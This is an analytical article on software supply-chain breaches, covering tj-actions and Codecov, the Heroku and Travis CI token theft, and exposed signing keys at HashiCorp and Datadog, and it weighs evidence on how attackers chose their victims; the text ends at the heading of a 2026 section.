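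Both counts are probably too low. GitGuardian found that the owners of 237 repositories had already deleted the logs of 256 runs, a sensible step that also removed the evidence. The counts also cover only public repositories. Private repositories that ran the malicious version would have printed their secrets too, but to logs that outsiders couldn't read, so the attacker had no obvious way to collect the secrets of companies' private projects, which may well have been the most valuable ones.

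### What the dependency tree counts

The much larger figure of 159,986 repositories comes from a tree that Gil and colleagues drew of the public projects connected to reviewdog/action-setup. It starts with the 3,047 direct users and passes through levels of 4,941 and 70,538. SecurityWeek reported that the analysis showed the potential impact was far greater than people had first believed.

The 159,986 repositories are only potential victims, because the tree includes two kinds of connection. Some actions contain reviewdog/action-setup, so their users ran the malicious code directly during the 109 minutes on 11 March. Other actions only use it in their own testing. Their users were safe unless the attacker stole a token from the testing pipeline, altered the action and waited for somebody to run the altered version. The attacker did this with changed-files, but would have had to repeat it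 many times to reach all 159,986 repositories.

The figure of 159,986 is an estimate of how far an attacker could have spread from reviewdog, while 218 is a count of repositories that leaked secrets after the attack on changed-files, so the second can't be treated as a share of the first. Gil and colleagues say the true tree was larger, because their search left out private repositories and began after some projects had removed the affected actions.

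Coinbase appears in this tree as a user of changed-files, two levels from reviewdog. The tree roughly maps the organisations that an attacker with one reviewdog token could consider targeting, and most of the information needed to draw it is public.

### Why a quiet attack became a loud one

Gil told Cybersecurity Dive that the attacker decided to go after everyone after Coinbase had found and fixed the problem. The timing fits that account well. Anyone watching agentkit would have seen the workflow disappear at 16:37 and could have guessed that somebody now knew about the tampered action. The tj-actions token was then likely to stop working soon, so the attacker had little to lose by using it in a way that people would notice.

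This explains the timing of the switch better than the method. The attacker could have targeted another rich company in the remaining time. Twenty minutes is also little time to prepare a new attack, so the code for the general attack may already have existed as a fallback. Gil and colleagues listed the reason for the switch as an open question in March. In April they were still asking why somebody would reveal the operation, after months of work, by printing the secrets in logs.

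The attacker may have used the wider attack to hide the one on Coinbase, since an investigator has no particular reason to look at one project when thousands are affected. The wider attack did obscure the target for a short time. On 15 March, Stiliadis guessed that the attacker was probably trying to compromise open-source packages in general. A wish to hide would also fit the attacker's other actions, which included encrypting the secrets taken from SpotBugs, restoring the reviewdog tag and using accounts that later vanished from GitHub. Gil and colleagues suspect that the attacker deliberately provoked GitHub into hiding those accounts. Even in the general attack, the attacker disguised the malicious change as a routine update by a well-known bot.

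As cover, though, the general attack was a poor choice, because it drew several security companies to the history of changed-files, where they found the version written for Coinbase. If the attacker had quietly moved the tag back, as with reviewdog, only Coinbase and the researcher who warned it might have known about the attempt. The attacker may have misjudged how much attention the general attack would bring.

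The attacker may instead have been opportunistic. They had a token that could reach thousands of projects, copying secrets from all of them took almost no extra effort, and some of the secrets might have been worth money. GitGuardian doubts that mass theft was the aim, because collecting secrets from logs is slow and most would have expired before the attacker got to them. It takes this as a sign that the attacker wanted one particular repository.

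That argument is fairly weak. The attacker had already used a public log to get the tj-actions token, and a personal access token or cloud key found in a log can still be useful hours later. GitGuardian's researchers systematically collected logs from the affected projects after the attack. The SpotBugs theft gives a better reason to doubt that the attack was opportunistic, because the attacker had encrypted the secrets stolen there. Someone who wanted to collect secrets privately could have done the same again. Printing them in public logs exposed them to every other thief and gave the owners a reason to replace them at once.

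Failure at Coinbase is the best-supported explanation because the switch came twenty minutes after a specific event, but it doesn't exclude the others. An attacker who had just lost the main target could have wanted both to confuse investigators and to see what else turned up. Stiliadis reported no evidence that anyone had used the leaked secrets to alter other projects' packages, and nobody has published evidence that the attacker searched the logs for a second victim.

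### The attacker, and other possible targets

On 21 March 2025, Wiz published a profile of the attacker based on GitHub identities linked to the attack. It concluded that the attacker was active in the cryptocurrency world, spoke French and English, and worked hours that matched those in Europe or Africa. An interest in cryptocurrency would help explain the choice of Coinbase. It also makes an ordinary financial motive plausible, though Wiz doesn't say whether the attacker was a criminal, worked for a government or acted alone.

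The working hours are the weakest part, at least on the public evidence. The attacker's actions in the timeline by Gil and colleagues fall between about 11:00 and 03:00 UTC, which fits somebody in eastern North America at least as well as a European who worked late. Wiz may have seen more activity than the timeline contains.

Later accounts still don't name the attacker. Hahami's summary of his August 2025 talk refers only to "the adversary", and McCarthy's September account doesn't identify anyone either. Without a known attacker, this attack can't be compared with others by the same person, which might show what they usually want from a victim.

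It is also not known whether Coinbase was the only organisation the attacker singled out. Gil and colleagues said in March that they couldn't tell. Hahami wrote in August that "more highly-popular projects were targeted" in the campaign, but didn't name them in the summary. They could have been final targets like Coinbase or projects used to reach other targets, like SpotBugs. Only additional final targets would change our understanding of how the attacker chose victims.

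The SpotBugs maintainer worried about the other projects the attacker could access with the stolen token, but found no further damage. Gil and colleagues were still checking in April. Some evidence may be permanently lost. While experimenting with agentkit, the attacker used their first Coinbase account to try four other versions of tj-actions/changed-files, all of which had disappeared by the time Gil and colleagues looked for them.

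## Sorting stolen secrets by owner: Codecov, Heroku and Travis CI

The malicious code that ran in Coinbase's pipeline contained its victim's name. Four years earlier, the attacker who broke into Codecov had taken secrets from every build job that ran a corrupted script, so the attacker could choose among victims only afterwards. Codecov measures code coverage, the share of a program's code that its automated tests run. In 2021, many customers' build jobs sent in their test results using a short script called the Bash Uploader, which they downloaded from Codecov's website on every run. Anyone who could change the copy on the website could run code in all those pipelines.

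### A key left in a Docker image

Codecov also offered a version that customers could run on their own servers, published as a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Docker images are built in layers, one for each step, and a file deleted in a later step can remain in an earlier layer. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), one such layer held a key to the Google storage account where it kept the upload script. Anyone could download the image. The attacker extracted the key and used it to alter the script.

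The attacker added a single line that sent data from the build job to an outside server and let the script run as usual. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) dates the first alteration to 31 January and counts 108 periods, up to 1 April, in which customers could have received the malicious version. Codecov's GitHub Action relied on the same script, so pinning the action to a commit hash would not have protected a project if the pinned code still fetched the script from Codecov's website. Customers who ran Codecov on their own servers were very unlikely to be affected, even though the key had come from their version of the product.

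The attacker also disguised the server that received the data. In *Securing the Supply Chain*, Rapid7, a security company that was itself a victim, traces the server through its regular surveys of the internet. The server appeared around 1 February and forwarded visitors to Codecov's real website, so anyone who opened the strange address in a browser would have seen a familiar page. The forwarding stopped by 22 February, presumably because the server's rightful owner had noticed it. Around 7 March the attacker set up a second server that looked more like Codecov's own.

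On the morning of 1 April, a customer reported that the checksum of the downloaded script didn't match the one Codecov published on GitHub. A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. Codecov later admitted that it had never fully documented how to compare the two, which may be why nobody had reported a mismatch in the previous two months. The company removed the malicious line on 1 April and told its customers on 15 April.

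### Why the stolen secrets were easy to sort

The added line collected the job's environment variables, which are settings that a build job passes to the programs it runs. These often include secrets. The line also collected the address of the repository that the job was building. On GitHub, that address contains the name of the person or organisation that owns the repository, so the attackers could tell whose secrets they had stolen.

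The attacker could use the label to sort all the stolen secrets by name without trying any keys, but its presence doesn't prove that they did. An attacker who planned to try every GitHub token would also have wanted the label, because it identifies the repository to open with each one.

The secrets went to the attacker's server and not into public logs, so the attacker could collect them from private projects as easily as from public ones. This also kept outsiders from counting the leaks, which Endor Labs and GitGuardian were later able to do for tj-actions. Codecov had about 29,000 customers, according to Arete's *Codecov Bash Uploader Supply Chain Attack*, but Gizmodo noted that Codecov didn't say in its announcement how many the breach had affected. Confluent, a data-software company and one of the victims, put the number at more than 1,000 without giving a source.

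On 29 April, Codecov announced that it had obtained an incomplete set of the stolen variables and evidence of how the attacker might have used them. It began showing customers which of their repositories and variables were affected, and CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021) urged all users to check. Codecov could presumably match secrets to customers by the same labels that had helped the attacker. It didn't publish an account of which secrets the attacker had used and which they had ignored.

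### The investigators' account

Within a week of Codecov's announcement, Reuters' *Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites* (2021) reported that the breach went much further than the company had disclosed. Investigators told Reuters that the hackers had gained restricted access to hundreds of customers' networks, using automation to copy credentials quickly and raid other resources.

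*Hundreds of networks reportedly hacked in Codecov supply chain attack* quotes an anonymous federal investigator as saying that the hackers "put extra effort" into getting inside other makers of software development programs, as well as companies such as IBM that provide technology services to many customers. Such companies would be attractive because each might hold credentials for many others, and the investigator thought the hackers could reach thousands of other restricted systems.

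The extra effort, if the investigator was right about it, shows that somebody chose among the owners of the secrets, whereas the automation shows only that somebody used them. A script could have found which keys worked, and people could then have focused on the most promising companies. But nobody has published how many companies received this attention or what it involved.

IBM said it had so far found no changes to its own or its clients' code. Sharma noted in *Codecov hackers infiltrate hundreds of customer networks* that IBM's spokeswoman hadn't said whether the hackers had taken any credentials. IBM's statement doesn't contradict the investigator's, because an intruder can copy code or read a database without altering anything.

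The investigator spoke before most of the known victims came forward, and several of them were the kind of company the investigator had described. But federal investigators may already have known who the victims were, so the description may not have been a prediction. If they did know, the later announcements confirm that these companies were hit but provide little evidence about whether the attacker preferred them.

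### What the victims lost

Seven customers disclosed that the breach had affected them. One was HashiCorp, which makes tools for running cloud systems. According to SecurityWeek, HashiCorp reported that the attack had exposed a signing key but that it had found no sign of anyone using it. An intruder got into private code belonging to the other six.

Besides Confluent, four of the six companies published their own accounts: Twilio (2021), Rapid7 (2021), Mercari (2021) and the insurer Coalition, in *Incident report in response to the recent Codecov breach* (2021). The sixth, monday.com, reported its loss in a filing to the US financial regulator before its stock-market listing. Tech Newsday's *Codecov Hackers Accessed Monday.com Source Code* (2021) quoted the filing.

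| Company | Business | What the intruder reached besides code |
|---|---|---|
| Twilio | Communications software | A small number of customers' email addresses |
| Rapid7 | Security software and monitoring | Internal credentials, and alert data about some customers |
| Confluent | Data software | References to some customers, and documents related to them |
| monday.com | Workflow software | A list of web addresses for forms that customers had made public |
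| Coalition | Cyber insurance | Possibly some secrets, but no personal data |
| Mercari | Online marketplace | 27,927 records about customers, business partners and staff |

Most of these companies used Codecov only for minor parts of their business. Rapid7 had the script on a single server that built internal tools for its monitoring service. Twilio used it in a small number of projects that weren't critical to its main products. Coalition had already stopped using Codecov, so Codecov didn't warn it, but a read-only token that Codecov had used to access Coalition's GitHub account apparently still worked. An attacker who found a working token in an unimportant pipeline could use it to read anything else it gave access to.

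Twilio replaced its exposed secrets as soon as Codecov warned it, but the attacker had already copied a set of its repositories. GitHub told Twilio about the copying on 22 April. Coalition got a similar notice the same day and Mercari a day later. All three learned from GitHub, not from their own monitoring, that someone was misusing their accounts.

Mercari suffered the most serious loss. *E-commerce Giant Suffers Major Data Breach in Codecov Incident* reports that the intruder had access to Mercari's private repositories and then to other systems between 13 and 18 April. The exposed records included 17,085 about payments to sellers, which contained bank account numbers. By August, Mercari had found no sign that anyone had misused the data. None of the six companies reported that the intruder had altered its code.

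The dates suggest that the attacker was in a hurry. Codecov fixed the script on 1 April, but the intruder copied Coalition's code on 12 April and was in Mercari's systems until three days after Codecov's public announcement. The fix cut off the supply of new secrets, and the attacker could have guessed that customers would soon replace the old ones. Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts that someone in that position will use what they have. But only these two companies gave exact dates, and those dates don't show whether the attacker was less active in February and March.

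### Would random victims look any different?

Five of the seven companies sell software or technology services to other businesses, which is consistent with the investigator's remark. But the list might look much the same if the attacker had no preference, because software companies are likely to use a tool like Codecov and may be more willing to disclose a breach.

A random selection of seven Codecov customers would include at least five technology suppliers of this kind 42% of the time if such suppliers made up 60% of all customers, but only about 3% of the time if they made up 30%. The list is therefore evidence of targeting only if these suppliers were a minority of Codecov's customers, and nobody has published their share.

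Arete names 11 customers. Roughly half are technology companies, including Atlassian, GoDaddy and IBM, and the others include a bank, a newspaper and the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. If six in 11 customers are technology companies, choosing customers at random would produce at least five suppliers 31% of the time. The true share of technology companies may well be higher, because lists of customers tend to feature household names and a tool for testing code appeals most to companies that write a lot of it.

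Disclosure also depends on circumstances unrelated to the attacker. monday.com was about to go public and had to describe its risks to investors. Mercari had exposed personal data and had to deal with Japan's privacy regulator. Coalition said data privacy laws did not formally require it to disclose anything, but it advises clients on handling breaches and wanted to follow its own advice. A manufacturer that had lost some source code but no personal data would have had much less reason to make an announcement. If Reuters' figure is right, there were hundreds of victims, and the seven that came forward are far from a random sample.

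The investigator's categories are also broad enough to cover almost any company on the list, though Mercari is the hardest to fit. Even Coalition, an insurer, arguably provides technology services to many customers, because it scans its policyholders' public code for exposed secrets.

The intruder's actions inside these companies don't settle the matter either. The victims found no attempts to tamper with their products, though one might expect some if the aim was to reach the suppliers' own customers. But Coalition's token and the intruder's access to Confluent's code were read-only, so tampering by that route was impossible. Reading private code is a sensible next step for someone looking for more secrets, but an ordinary thief of source code would do the same.

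So the public list of victims adds very little to the case for deliberate selection, which depends almost entirely on one unnamed investigator. That person's view could still be well founded, because investigators may have seen how the intruder behaved across hundreds of networks, including those of banks and retailers that never disclosed a breach. The public list doesn't allow that kind of comparison.

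### How the attacker got the Heroku tokens

In April 2022 an attacker again used stolen tokens to copy private code from GitHub, but this time GitHub publicly described how the attacker had picked the victims.

The tokens belonged to customers of two services. Heroku, owned by Salesforce, runs its customers' applications, and Travis CI builds and tests software. Customers could connect either service to their GitHub accounts so that it could fetch new code automatically, and GitHub issued the service an OAuth token for each connected account. Ducklin (2022), in *GitHub issues final report on supply-chain source code intrusions*, compares such a token to a "sub-password". An attacker who reached a service's stored tokens didn't need to corrupt anybody's build job.

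Heroku's *April 2022 Incident Review* (2022) reports that the attacker found a token for a machine account, which is used by software rather than a person, in an archived private repository of Heroku's code. Heroku thought the attacker had reached the repository through another company's integration with it, but could never confirm which one. On 7 April the attacker used the machine account to get into a Heroku database and download customers' GitHub tokens. The attacker began gathering information about customers' repositories the next day and copied some of Heroku's private code on 9 April.

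The attacker took other data from Heroku, including customers' usernames and hashed (scrambled) passwords. On 16 May, more than a month after the theft, Heroku discovered that the attacker had also downloaded a database of settings for customers' build pipelines.

Travis CI disputed that its customers had lost anything. According to its *SECURITY BULLETIN* (2022), the hacker had obtained only a key connecting Heroku with Travis CI, which gave no access to customers' repositories. But GitHub had high confidence that the attacker had used tokens from both services to download private code. Consensys (2022), which makes the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, also said it had reviewed its own logs and GitHub's and confirmed a breach through the Travis CI integration. GitHub's account is more convincing because the copying took place on GitHub, where Travis CI would not have had the full records.

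### GitHub's five steps

On 27 April, GitHub described what the attacker had done with the tokens. The steps, as given in GitHub's *Security alert* (2022), were:

1. The attacker logged in to GitHub's programming interface with the stolen tokens.
2. For most people who had connected the affected applications, the attacker listed the organisations to which the person belonged.
3. The attacker chose targets from those organisations.
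4. For the accounts of interest, the attacker listed the private repositories.
5. The attacker copied some of those repositories.

GitHub concluded that the attacks were "highly targeted" because the attacker listed the organisations of a large group of users, also listed the repositories of a smaller group, and downloaded private code from only dozens of organisations. GitHub notified these groups separately, starting on 18 April with those whose code the attacker had copied. Four days later it notified those whose repositories the attacker had listed but not downloaded.

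The third step, the attacker's choice, is an inference, because GitHub's logs record only requests. Many accounts may have had no private repositories worth copying. The attacker also ran out of time, because Heroku finished cancelling its GitHub tokens on 16 April (Heroku, 2022). An attacker who planned to copy everything, but listed everyone's organisations first, might have left a similar record when the tokens stopped working.

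GitHub's explanation is still more likely. An attacker choosing victims by name had a very good reason to look up each user's organisations first, but one who wanted everything had little reason to, because a token's holder can list the private repositories its user can open without that step. GitHub could also see the order and timing of the requests, which would help it distinguish a selective attacker from an interrupted one, though it published neither. However, GitHub had some interest in calling the attack targeted, since that would reassure the many customers who had lost nothing.

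GitHub didn't say what made an organisation attractive. The known victims include Heroku, Consensys and the npm registry, which GitHub owns. An attacker interested in money might choose a cryptocurrency company like Consensys, and one who wanted to reach other companies might choose npm or Heroku. But these are only three of dozens of victims, and as with Codecov, we know only about those that came forward. The attacker may also have copied Heroku's code because they already had access to its systems.

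Heroku had warned that the stolen tokens might let someone change customers' code as well as read it, but the activities GitHub described involved only reading and copying. GitHub suspected that the attacker was searching the copied code for secrets that would open other systems.

### From npm's code to its cloud account

At npm, the attacker used one of the stolen tokens to copy a set of private repositories, some of which contained keys to npm's cloud account with Amazon Web Services (AWS). They then used one of those keys to enter the systems behind the npm registry, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2022).

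There the attacker took an old database backup and several files listing the contents of npm's storage. The backup included descriptions of every private package on npm as of April 2021. Private packages are code that organisations keep there for their own use. The backup also held the usernames, email addresses and hashed passwords of about 100,000 people, from a 2015 archive. The other files listed the names and versions of all private packages as of 10 April 2022. GitHub had said on 15 April that it didn't believe the attacker had reached any account data, but it corrected this six weeks later.

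The attacker also downloaded the contents of a small number of private packages, all belonging to two organisations, despite having the names of every private package and access to the storage that held them. This looks like a second round of selection, in which the attacker used npm to reach further victims, much as SpotBugs was used to reach Coinbase. GitHub told the two organisations but didn't name them publicly, so outsiders can't judge what they had in common or whether the attacker was after them from the start.

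The main alternative explanation is again a lack of time. The package lists date from 10 April, and GitHub detected the intruder on 12 April. The attacker may have downloaded packages from only two organisations before losing access, although two days would normally be enough to reach more than two.

The registry was a valuable target because programmers everywhere install its packages, so an attacker who could alter popular ones could have reached an enormous number of computers. GitHub checked every version of every package and was confident that the attacker hadn't changed any or published new ones. Either the attacker didn't plan to, or GitHub detected them before they did.

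Choosing npm also backfired on the attacker, because GitHub first noticed the campaign when somebody used a stolen AWS key there. By the evening of 13 April GitHub had discovered the wider theft of tokens, and three days later Heroku had cancelled every GitHub token issued through its dashboard. In the terms of the decision rule, one follow-on attack lost the attacker the use of the remaining tokens, only nine days after stealing them. Almost any other victim would have been safer for the attacker, because npm belonged to GitHub, the one company that could see how the attacker was using the tokens across its whole platform.

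Consensys had more warning than npm. GitHub notified it at 17:17 Eastern time on 18 April, and it disabled the Travis CI integration less than two hours later. Over the following weeks it searched the stolen code for secrets and replaced those it found. It reported no follow-on attack. The attacker may have found nothing useful, or Consensys may have replaced the secrets before anyone tried them.

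### What GitHub could see in each case

The five steps GitHub described are the best public evidence that an attacker sorted stolen secrets by owner. For Codecov, the public evidence is an anonymous remark and a few victims' statements. The two attacks may still have been more alike than this difference in evidence suggests, since both attackers held tokens that could be matched to named organisations and both copied private code.

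In both cases, GitHub could see what an attacker did with a GitHub token on its own platform, but not what they did with a cloud key or a database password. It could follow the attacker from npm's code into npm's AWS account only because it owned npm. If the attacker found similar keys in the other organisations' code, those organisations would have had to discover the intrusion themselves. GitHub also couldn't see what happened to the pipeline settings taken from Heroku.

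GitHub also had records of the Codecov attacker's activity. It told Twilio and Coalition which repositories the attacker had copied, and it enabled Coalition's investigators to date the copying to a single day. The public learned of these findings from the companies that chose to disclose them. If GitHub's records also show which Codecov customers' tokens the attacker tried and then abandoned, they could settle whether the attacker really preferred software makers.

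## When the stolen secret is a signing key: HashiCorp, Datadog and others

The Codecov breach exposed a signing key at HashiCorp. A signing key lets its holder pass off software as the owner's, so the owner's customers are most at risk. Unlike the secrets stolen from the other victims, it doesn't give access to any system.

### What a signature proves

To sign software, the publisher computes a checksum of the file, uses a private key to produce a signature from the checksum, and publishes the signature with the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) describes this as binding a publisher's identity to particular contents.

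*Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a valid signature shows nobody has changed the code since it was signed and identifies who controlled it then. It doesn't show that the code is harmless. A customer's computer keeps a list of public keys it trusts, and it accepts a thief's file signed with a stolen key just as it accepts a genuine one.

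NIST advises creating the key on a well-protected device and, in some cases, having two or more people approve each signature. That is slow for a company that releases software every few days. It is much easier to store the private key and its password in the build platform and let the release job sign the software, but then malicious code in that job can read the key like any other secret.

Some developers are even more careless and publish their signing keys alongside the passwords. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Android Apps Signing Key Protection*, collected 56,510 Android signing key files from public GitHub repositories and could open the files for 5,673 keys with passwords from the same repositories. They compared these keys with the signatures on more than 4,000 apps. Only 26 keys matched, but they had signed 278 apps, including 252 that manufacturers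 had preinstalled on their devices. An attacker could use the same comparison to sort stolen signing keys by value without alerting anybody.

Signing keys also last a long time. Google recommends that Android keys remain valid for at least 25 years, and a developer can't easily replace one without disrupting updates. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a signing key therefore has very high persistence.

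### What a thief needs besides the key

To use a stolen key, an attacker also has to get false software onto a computer that still trusts that key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) assumes an attacker who can answer a computer's request for an update. The attacker might do this by intercepting the computer's network traffic or by controlling a mirror, which is a copy of the download site run by someone else.

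In August 2008 an intruder at Red Hat, which publishes a version of Linux, got tampered packages of OpenSSH signed with the company's genuine key. OpenSSH is a program for logging in to other computers, so a tampered copy could have been very damaging. The intruder apparently never held the key, because Red Hat kept it in special hardware, but Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key. The intruder still lacked a way to deliver the packages. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2008-3844* (2008), no official source distributed them, and as of 27 August nobody knew of an unofficial source that did.

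The victim's computer must also still trust the key. A publisher can revoke a key by declaring it invalid, but this protects only computers that receive the declaration and act on it. In the same month, an intruder got into the signing server of Fedora, a related Linux project. Fedora sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have had. Anyone with the old key could have sent out a false replacement in the same way.

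A stolen signing key most endangers customers who get their software through mirrors, company caches or offline transfers. Kalu and Davis argue that signatures matter most on these routes, which the publisher doesn't control. Customers who download directly from the publisher's website are also protected by the site's own security.

### HashiCorp's key in the Codecov breach

A small number of HashiCorp's build pipelines ran Codecov's altered upload script. According to HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021), the secrets the script could access included the private key that the company used to sign the list of checksums published with each release. Customers can verify a download by checking the signature on the list, then checking that the file matches its listed checksum.

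HashiCorp signed its macOS and Windows programs and its Linux packages with other keys, which the breach didn't affect. A thief could therefore have forged a list of checksums, but not a Windows program that Windows would recognise as HashiCorp's.

HashiCorp first wrote that the key "was exposed" and, five days later, that it was "potentially exposed". The attacker probably received the key if one of the affected jobs ran at the wrong time, but HashiCorp didn't say whether it had confirmed this.

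The company began its response on 15 April, the day Codecov announced the breach, and had revoked the key by 22 April. An attacker who got the key on the first day of the breach would have had 81 days to use it before then.

HashiCorp checked its releases for tampering by comparing them with known good copies and examining logs, signatures and storage records. It then reviewed activity in its source code during the breach. It found no malicious changes. These checks are good evidence that the official downloads were clean, but they couldn't rule out a forgery elsewhere, because a thief can sign a file on their own computer without leaving a record with the publisher.

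HashiCorp published a new key and used it to re-sign most of its existing releases. Terraform, its tool for setting up cloud systems, was harder to fix because it downloads plug-ins and checks their signatures automatically. Each copy had the old public key built in and would trust it until the user upgraded. On 26 April, HashiCorp released updates for five generations of the program. It also kept the old signatures alongside the new ones so that existing installations would keep working.

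Even so, some users of the two oldest generations of Terraform could expect errors as new plug-ins came out. Newer generations labelled HashiCorp's own plug-ins "self-signed", and the company had to tell users that this was expected.

### CircleCI and the keys of four toolmakers

In December 2022 an attacker broke into CircleCI, another build platform, which had more than a million users. The attacker put malware on an engineer's laptop, stole a logged-in session and, on 22 December, copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys from the company's databases. The data was encrypted, but CircleCI (2023) found that the attacker had also taken encryption keys from a running program. The company told customers to assume the attacker had their secrets.

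By mid-January, fewer than five customers had told CircleCI of unauthorised access to their other systems. That figure covers only reported cases, and CircleCI said it could not tell whether the attacker had used a customer's secrets elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that the attacker tried keys quickly. SC Media (2023) reported that a researcher, Daniel Hückmann, was investigating the 27 December use of a decoy key for Amazon's cloud service. Herley had suggested planting worthless targets of this kind. The decoy's use five days after the theft would fit an attacker trying keys in bulk, but a careful attacker could also have been fooled by a single decoy.

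CircleCI advised every customer to replace every secret. At least four customers had stored signing keys there, according to notices from Datadog (2023), InfluxData (2023), Grafana Labs (2023) and HashiCorp (*HCSEC-2023-01*, 2023).

| Company | What the keys signed | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog | Older Linux packages of its monitoring software | Told customers to remove the key from their servers |
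| HashiCorp | Linux packages, Windows programs and Apple programs | Revoked the Windows key on 5 January and the other two on 24 April |
| InfluxData | Linux packages of its database software | Changed keys on 26 January and scheduled the old one's revocation for 27 April |
| Grafana Labs | Some of its programs, and installation files called Helm charts | Replaced one key and stopped signing Helm charts |

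HashiCorp's three keys covered the kinds of software that the Codecov breach had not affected. They did not include the checksum key HashiCorp had created in 2021. Grafana Labs no longer used CircleCI in its pipeline, but its keys were still stored there.

None of the four companies found evidence that the attacker had been able to read a key or that anyone had misused one.

### Datadog's retired key

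Datadog found only one secret in CircleCI that an attacker might misuse, an old private key stored with its passphrase. Datadog had used the key to sign early versions of the Agent, a monitoring program that customers install on their servers. It had never used the key to sign Agent 7, the newest generation mentioned in its notice.

Datadog had stopped signing with the key, but many customers' servers still trusted it. A Linux server of the affected type keeps a list of trusted keys, and upgrading a program doesn't necessarily remove old ones. A server upgraded from Agent 6 to Agent 7 might therefore still accept a fake package signed with the retired key. Datadog thought servers with Agent 7 were unlikely to be affected but advised customers to check those too.

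Removing the key took care because a server could list it as trusted in either of two places, and older versions of Datadog's installation tools could restore it after an administrator deleted it. Customers who removed the key could no longer install older releases signed with it, so for those still using Agent 5, Datadog issued a new release signed with its current key.

Datadog also gave customers a script that searched their servers for packages signed with the old key but not built by Datadog. This was a better test for misuse than inspecting the official downloads, because it could find a fake package that had reached a customer by another route. But it depended on customers running the script, and Datadog didn't publish the combined results.

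Datadog and InfluxData both stressed that a thief with the key would still have no access to their official download sites. That made an attack on all their customers at once unlikely, but it was less reassuring for customers whose servers fetched packages from elsewhere.

### Did anyone choose these companies?

All four companies make software that other organisations install on their own systems, often with extensive access. An attacker who wanted to reach many organisations through their suppliers would have good reason to want these keys. HashiCorp had keys at risk in both breaches. From the list, it could easily look as if someone was targeting toolmakers.

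However, where the keys were stored explains the list just as well. Both attackers copied secrets in bulk, so any signing key within their reach would have been exposed, whether or not they were looking for one. HashiCorp was affected twice because it used both services.

The list of known CircleCI victims is also biased towards companies with signing keys. A company can replace a cloud password without telling anybody, but if it replaces a signing key, it has to tell its customers, or their updates may fail. Toolmakers would therefore be prominent on the list even if the attacker had never looked at their keys.

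The lack of reported misuse doesn't settle the question either. GitHub could reconstruct the 2022 code theft from its own records, but nobody has a comparable record of how a stolen signing key is used. If an attacker sent one false package to one organisation, the publisher might never know unless the victim found and reported it.

Most thieves would probably leave these keys alone. A stolen cloud key can give a criminal immediate access to something worth money, but a signing key also requires a way to deliver the signed software to victims, which may be harder to obtain than the key. Signing keys are far more valuable to an attacker who can already reach a particular target, such as a state service that can intercept the target's traffic.

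Such an attacker would also sort the stolen secrets differently. A signing key carries the supplier's name rather than the victim's, so the attacker would start with the intended victim and look for any key that the victim's computers trusted. HashiCorp's key might be useful because of a single customer. Evidence that the attacker chose deliberately would then be on that customer's systems, and HashiCorp's own investigation would be unlikely to find it.

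### Replacing a key that may be safe

HashiCorp revoked its Linux package key in April 2023 because it was "unable to prove" that the CircleCI breach hadn't exposed the key, according to a reply in the company forum thread *Hashicorp package repos and cloud-init*. That is a demanding standard, because replacing a key makes some work for every customer whether or not a thief has the old one.

Suppose a publisher has 20,000 customers and changing keys costs each of them $100 of work, or $2 million in total. If a successful attack would cost them $1 billion altogether, replacing the key is worthwhile when the chance of such an attack exceeds 0.2%. If there is a 20% chance that somebody stole the key, that means replacing it is worthwhile when the thief would have more than a 1% chance of using it to deliver fake software.

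How disruptive it is to revoke a signing key depends partly on how the operating system treats revoked keys. HashiCorp could revoke its Windows key almost immediately, because its programs carried trusted timestamps and Windows would still accept those signed before the revocation. The key was also due to expire two weeks later. Revoking the Apple certificate would stop customers from opening any program signed with it.

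HashiCorp therefore gave Apple users 90 days to download newly signed versions and kept the old Linux key valid for the same period, so both keys remained valid until four months after the CircleCI theft. Meanwhile, it watched public channels for signs of misuse and was ready to revoke the keys early. This was a reasonable compromise, though such monitoring is more likely to catch a widespread attack than a single fake package sent to one victim.

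Replacing a key can also cause trouble years later. HashiCorp set its 2021 checksum key to expire after five years. In March 2026, it announced in *HCSEC-2026-03* (2026) that it had extended the key to 2030 and that customers didn't need to do anything. When the original date passed in April, pipelines that downloaded Terraform began to fail because several installation tools carried their own copy of the key with the old expiry date, as Fee explains in *HashiCorp GPG Key Expired* (2026). Fee works for a competitor, but HashiCorp also reported failures in its installer and in part of Terraform.

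Mistakes during a key replacement can weaken the signature check. In January 2023 Grafana Labs published a file containing both its new key and the notice revoking the old one. Some package managers couldn't process it, so the company removed the notice. When HashiCorp changed its Linux package key in September 2026, its website for a time showed an out-of-date fingerprint, a short code that identifies the key. A customer who checked the new key against it would have seen a mismatch, just as with a forged key. Administrators who see enough false alarms may start to ignore them.

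Leaving an exposed key in use is usually still worse than replacing it, because a thief can wait years for a way to deliver software signed with it, and the publisher may never notice the misuse. Companies can make replacement easier by planning for it. InfluxData now has customers trust a primary key, and it can issue new signing keys under that key without changing its fingerprint. InfluxData's *Package Signing Key Rotation* (2025) describes a planned change that began in August 2025 and finished the following January. Grafana Labs instead decided that having a signing key for its Helm charts wasn't worth the risk, because few customers checked the signatures.

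Newer systems avoid storing a long-lived key. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) describes services that check the signer's identity and issue a short-lived certificate for a key created just for that signing. Someone who copied such a key from a build job would have little time to use it. An attacker who controlled the job while it ran might still get counterfeit software signed, much as the intruder at Red Hat did without taking the key.

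## When one group steals the secrets and another picks the victim: the campaigns of 2026

In 2026 a loose criminal group called TeamPCP put malicious code into a series of programming tools, stole secrets from thousands of organisations and worked with other criminals to make money from them. A company could therefore receive a ransom demand from people who had no part in the theft.

TeamPCP appeared in late 2025. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that it was "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" with no single operator. In August 2026 Australian police arrested two men alleged to be leading members. The police estimate that the campaign led to the theft of more than 500,000 credentials, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*.

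### From Trivy to LiteLLM

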